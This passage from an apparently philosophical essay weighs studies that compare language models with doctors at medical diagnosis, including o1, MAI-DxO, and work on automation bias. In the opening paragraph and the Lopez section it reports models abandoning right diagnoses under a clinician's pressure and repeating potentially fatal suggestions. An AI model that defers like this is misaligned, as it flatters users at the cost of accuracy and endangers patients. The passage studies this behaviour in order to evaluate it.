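The first three failures give the critic's objection little support, since experts have them too and nobody has shown that current models have them more often. Accepting invented findings and yielding to pressure could support it better. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned two in five of its right answers because a senior colleague preferred another option, though GPT-4.1's answers barely changed. Experienced doctors seem very unlikely to yield as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but nobody has tested them.

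Models have an advantage over doctors because they don't get tired. However, Braitsch and colleagues cite research showing that models do worse in conversations with many turns and can lose track of facts in the middle of a long text. Starting a new conversation with a summary can fix this, and is easier than finding a rested doctor at night.

Follow-up is harder for a model to replace. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with an unexplained gut feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague, and give the parents careful advice on what to watch for. The advice to parents helps even when the doctor has noticed nothing wrong. The doctor who told the man with chest pain to come back if a rash appeared did not need to spot the shingles that day. A chatbot can give the same advice, and often does, but it won't examine him when he returns. It also won't find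 out that he had shingles unless somebody builds a system that contacts patients and records what happened.

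## Doctors and models on the same patients

The weaknesses described so far appeared mostly in tests that researchers built to expose them. If these weaknesses matter for patients, a model should make more wrong diagnoses than doctors do, given the same information about the same patients. And if experts are better at noticing when something doesn't fit, they should catch the model's mistakes when they work with it.

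### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's December 2024 reasoning model, o1, with two attending physicians. They used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text of the record at three points: at triage, when a patient arrives and staff decide how urgent the case is; after an emergency doctor had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

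Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without being told who wrote them. A 5 meant the list included the exact diagnosis, and a 4 meant it included something very close. The table shows how often lists from each source scored 4 or 5.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
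| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was ahead of both doctors at every stage, and the differences were significant at the first two. Compared with the average of the two doctors, o1 was right about 11 more patients at triage, 11 or 12 more after the examination, and 5 or 6 more at admission. On this measure, the gap was about as wide after the examination as at triage, where Brodeur and colleagues describe it as widest. It's safer to say that the model's lead was large early on and had roughly halved by admission.

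Two doctors can't represent the profession, and with only 76 patients, each percentage could easily be off by ten points. The scoring also wasn't fully blind, because the lists sometimes revealed their source. Scorers could guess whether each list came from a person or a model, or answer "can't tell". One scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists but guessed correctly for about 15%, so nearly all of that scorer's guesses were right. This probably didn't create the gap, but it is a reason not to rely on its exact size. The same team titled its 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published title leaves out "superhuman".

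The doctors in this comparison also worked from the record alone, without seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often have more urgent decisions to make than naming the disease, such as what to treat at once and whether to send the patient home.

### Why early differentials can look both strong and weak

Rao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models usually failed to produce an acceptable differential early in a case. Much of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. Suppose a model lists a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a strained muscle, pneumonia and shingles for the man with chest pain. Brodeur's scorers would give this list 5, because it includes shingles and the wrong entries don't lower the score. Under Rao's all-or-nothing scoring, one omission or one wrong entry would make the same list a failure.

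The two studies also measured different things. Rao's team tested no doctors, while Brodeur's team measured how much better a model did than doctors, who missed about half of the diagnoses at triage. A model can do rather badly with little information and still outperform doctors. In both studies, models did better when they had more information.

The model's lead may have shrunk by the time of admission because the record then contained test results and notes from the doctors who had ordered them, which would have pointed every reader towards the same few diseases. At triage, a reader has to think of the possibilities from a few lines of text. A model that has learned from descriptions of thousands of diseases has an advantage there, which fits Norman's view that good diagnosis depends mainly on having the right knowledge.

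### Choosing the questions and tests

The Boston model only read information that others had collected, but in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made models and doctors collect it themselves. The Microsoft team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

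A language model, o4-mini, acts as a gatekeeper that has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, since replying "not available" would reveal that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that leaked the diagnosis. Another model, o3, grades the final answers, and the program adds up what the tests would have cost.

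Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the hypotheses, one chooses tests, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the others' work for consistency. The fifth looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. On the monitoring reading of the objection, a model can't do that job.

One patient came into hospital for alcohol withdrawal and then drank hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, raised the possibility early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital. After a question about hand sanitiser and a blood test to confirm the answer, it got the diagnosis right for $795.

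Nori and colleagues found other cases in which o3 alone stuck to its first idea and the panel did not. Yet across all 304 cases, the panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main benefit was a drop in the average testing bill from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more in accuracy. So an explicit check made up for poor monitoring mainly in the weaker models, and the strongest model of the time did well without it.

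Nori's team recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted 56 of the cases and got 20% right, and the best doctor got 41%. But the researchers had forbidden them to use search engines or any other online source, because the cases and their answers are on the internet. The doctors also couldn't ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, which a family doctor would do with nearly any patient in this set.

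Microsoft's team published a newer version in *Science* in October 2026 that added a second group of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

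The doctors' 36% is the fairer figure to compare with the system's score, since a language model has in effect already been trained on the textbooks. Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, but it was still 47 points below the system's. Some of that gap comes from comparing one generalist with a system that covers every specialty. Elstein's group found that doctors' skill varies greatly from one kind of problem to another, so no single doctor would do well on cases from all of medicine. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a hospital team, but neither version tested a team. The emergency cases are better evidence, because generalists can reasonably be expected to diagnose them.

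None of the patients in the journal's cases were healthy or had a minor complaint, so a system that suspected something rare in everybody would not be penalized. In an ordinary clinic, the same system would frighten many people and order many needless scans. Nori's team acknowledges that it couldn't measure false alarms.

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised the usual exam questions in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His objection is a good one, and it also applies to the simulation, though less strongly. In the 2025 version, each case still opened with a short summary, and the gatekeeper answered in clinical language. If a real patient said that his shirt hurts, the gatekeeper would be more likely to report pain on light touch in a strip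 on the left side of the chest, and putting it that way is already part of the diagnosis. The simulation is therefore good evidence about choosing questions and tests, but weak evidence against the grounding reading, which concerns how what the patient presents is put into words.

### Why it matters which patients each gets wrong

Two equally accurate diagnosticians can help each other a lot if they misdiagnose different patients, but may not help at all if they misdiagnose the same ones. Suppose a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 20 patients out of 100. When they disagree, a second doctor decides between them and chooses correctly 80% of the time. When they agree, nobody reviews the case. For simplicity, assume that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis.

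If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 4$$

patients. The doctor alone will be wrong about 16, and so will the model alone, which makes 32 disagreements. The second doctor gets a fifth of those wrong, so the total number of errors is

$$4 + 0.2 \times 32 = 10.4$$

or about half of what either would make alone. If the doctor and the model fail on exactly the same 20 patients, they never disagree and all 20 errors remain.

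| Patients both get wrong | Disagreements | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 32 | 10.4 |
| 12 (partly shared) | 16 | 15.2 |
| 20 (identical errors) | 0 | 20 |

In a 2025 study, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues gave five language models from 2023 and 2024 more than 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform, then used a formula to combine the answers. Groups that contained both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. Adding one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, and so did adding one doctor to a group of models. The models together beat most individual doctors, but when the models were wrong, a doctor often had the right answer.

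So doctors and models make partly different mistakes. On Kim's trap questions, too, DeepSeek R1 did no worse on the ones that most of the doctors missed than on the rest. This is a problem for anyone who takes the same-standard reply to mean that experts and models do the same thing. If they recognised the same patterns in the same way, they should fail on the same patients. But the difference doesn't make either inferior, since each fails on patients who are easy for the other.

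The benefit also depends on the two being fairly close in accuracy. Suppose a newer model diagnoses 95 patients in 100 correctly and a doctor 70, again with independent errors. On average, they will disagree about 32 patients, with the model right in 28.5 cases and the doctor in 3.5. A doctor who always trusted their own judgement over the model's would be wrong in about eight of every nine disagreements. The doctor could still correct some of the model's errors, but only if someone can work out which of the disagreements those are.

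### Doctors checking models

Zöller's formula combined answers that people and models had given separately. On a ward, the doctor sees the model's answer and decides what to do with it, which has often worked less well. In an earlier study that Brodeur and colleagues used as a baseline, 50 generalist physicians diagnosed six unpublished cases. The median score was 74% for doctors with the usual references and 76% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Either the doctors didn't know how to get good answers from the model, or they got them and preferred their own.

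Doctors who follow a bad model may do worse than they would alone, though ignoring a good one means losing its help. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice "automation bias". Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how a model's predictions affect diagnosis in a 2023 study of 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a sound image-reading program raised that figure by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a program deliberately built to use shortcuts lowered it by about 11. The flawed program tended, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

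Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting what the program had relied on. With the flawed program, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. The explanations made little difference, and accuracy still fell by about 9 points. This is a problem for critics who trust doctors to spot a model's shortcuts, because most of these clinicians didn't act on the shortcut even when it was on the screen.

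In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o available. The group given only sound advice scored 84.9%. The other group, for whom the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases, scored 73.3%.

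That is a difference of 11.6 points across all six cases. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Some of this drop may be the loss of good advice, but the trial had no group working without AI to measure that. A doctor who would score 75% alone and 85% with sound advice could ignore the flawed advice completely and still score 10 points lower than with sound advice. So the trial, unlike Jabbour's experiment, can't show that flawed advice made anyone do worse than they would have alone. It does show that trained doctors didn't reliably catch the errors and replace them with the right answer.

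### Models checking doctors

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, reversed the roles. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

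When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. A model could achieve this by copying the clinician's list, so the cases where that list left out the right diagnosis are more revealing. In those cases, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 points less often than they had alone. GPT-4o, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the study, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 fell by about 10 points without reasoning and by 2 to 4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

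The clinician in this condition also proposed harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by how much damage they might do. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once. GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%, both at their highest reasoning settings. Keeping only the suggestions a model made in more than half of its runs cut the average across all models from 32% to 5%.

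Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue with the model, using only cases in which the model had the right diagnosis on its list. If the model's final answer was wrong, the clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible alternative.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
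| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

A useful model would keep its right answers (a high figure in the first column) and drop its wrong ones when the clinician is right (a low figure in the second), and none of these models does both. GPT-4o deferred to nearly everyone, so a clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a right answer, but it also kept its wrong answer in almost three quarters of the cases where the clinician was right.

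The ratio of the two columns roughly indicates how much a doctor can learn from a model changing its answer. The ratio is 1.03 for GPT-4o, about 1.9 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and 4.2 for GPT-5 with the most reasoning. GPT-5 with the most reasoning changes its answer much less often, but when it does, the change is better evidence that the doctor is right. The two rates come from different sets of cases, and the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so the ratios are only approximate.

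The models also differed in which kind of pressure they yielded to more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right diagnosis 74% of the time when the clinician asserted another one without giving reasons, and 43% when the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning, by contrast, yielded to 17% of bare assertions and 46% of arguments. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine an argument more critically than a flat statement from someone who sounds like an authority. They didn't test this, but the contrast is further evidence that how easily a model yields depends on its training.

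When the clinician's notes began with a statement of low confidence, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost because of the misleading list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than it had alone. If a model is easily swayed, the researchers recommend asking for its own list before giving it the doctor's opinion. A doctor seeking an independent opinion from a colleague would be wise to do the same.

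No doctors took Lopez's test, so it can't show directly whether they resist bad advice better than models do. The closest comparisons are Jabbour's clinicians, who lost 11 points, and Qazi's physicians, who scored perhaps 23 points lower on the affected cases. These losses are larger than the average model's 5.4 points and smaller than GPT-4o's 29.8, but the tasks and scores differed too much to rank doctors against models. The results give little support to the claim that doctors catch bad suggestions and models accept them, since both accepted many and some recent models accepted very few.

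### Use in clinics

Experiments with written cases leave out most of what happens in a consultation, including the pressure of other patients waiting. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some of the clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them when something looked wrong, but the clinicians made every decision. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

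These are relative reductions. If clinicians without the tool had made diagnostic errors in 25 visits out of 100, those with it would have made them in 21. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the diagnosis, so even a real improvement in diagnosis would be hard to detect from their recovery. OpenAI had an interest in the result. Penda had also coached its staff to act on the warnings, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

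Penda's use of the model is directly relevant to the monitoring reading. The clinician made the diagnosis and the model checked for anything that didn't fit, which reverses the roles people usually imagine. Errors fell, which means that a fair number of the warnings were right and that clinicians acted on them. A model can evidently help detect other people's mistakes even if it is poor at detecting its own. The same may be true of doctors, since a colleague's diagnostic mistakes are usually easier to see than one's own.

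Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, in which researchers follow new patients rather than review old records. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The Express Tribune reports that the work will take place in emergency waiting rooms. Such a study would test the grounding reading much better than the simulation did, because the system would have to get the facts from people who are in pain and don't know which details matter.

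### What accuracy can settle

A critic who says a model is unreliable because it lacks some ability is making a prediction about its results. On the Boston records, o1 did better than two doctors who presumably had that ability. Perhaps o1 has it too, perhaps naming a disease from a written record doesn't require it, or perhaps o1 makes up for lacking it with wider knowledge. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but under any of them the critic can no longer use the missing ability as a reason to expect worse diagnoses from records like those.

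Accuracy can also rule out some of the cruder explanations of how a model reaches a diagnosis. A model could not have memorised the answers for the Boston patients unless their private hospital records were in its training text, which is very unlikely. o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of the cases published before its training text ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Block's look-up machine would have done well on the earlier cases and failed completely on the later ones.

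Shortcuts are harder to rule out this way because all 76 patients came from one hospital, and a model might benefit from some local habit in how the triage staff write their notes. The early COVID-19 programs also looked excellent until researchers tried them on X-rays from elsewhere. Repeating the comparison in other hospitals would address this problem. If a model kept its lead across many of them, there would be very little left for the content reading to explain.

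An average also doesn't show which patients a system gets wrong. Two systems can both be right 80% of the time, even if one misses pulled muscles and the other misses heart attacks. Using a set of teaching cases, Brodeur's team measured what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each early list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than the doctors' figure, so the model's lead in overall accuracy did not clearly extend to these diagnoses.

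Diagnostic scores don't show whether the model understands anything. Searle's argument assumes perfect answers, so high scores can't refute it. Low scores wouldn't show that the model understands nothing, either. The two Boston doctors missed about half of the diagnoses at triage, and nobody would conclude that they didn't know what the diseases were.
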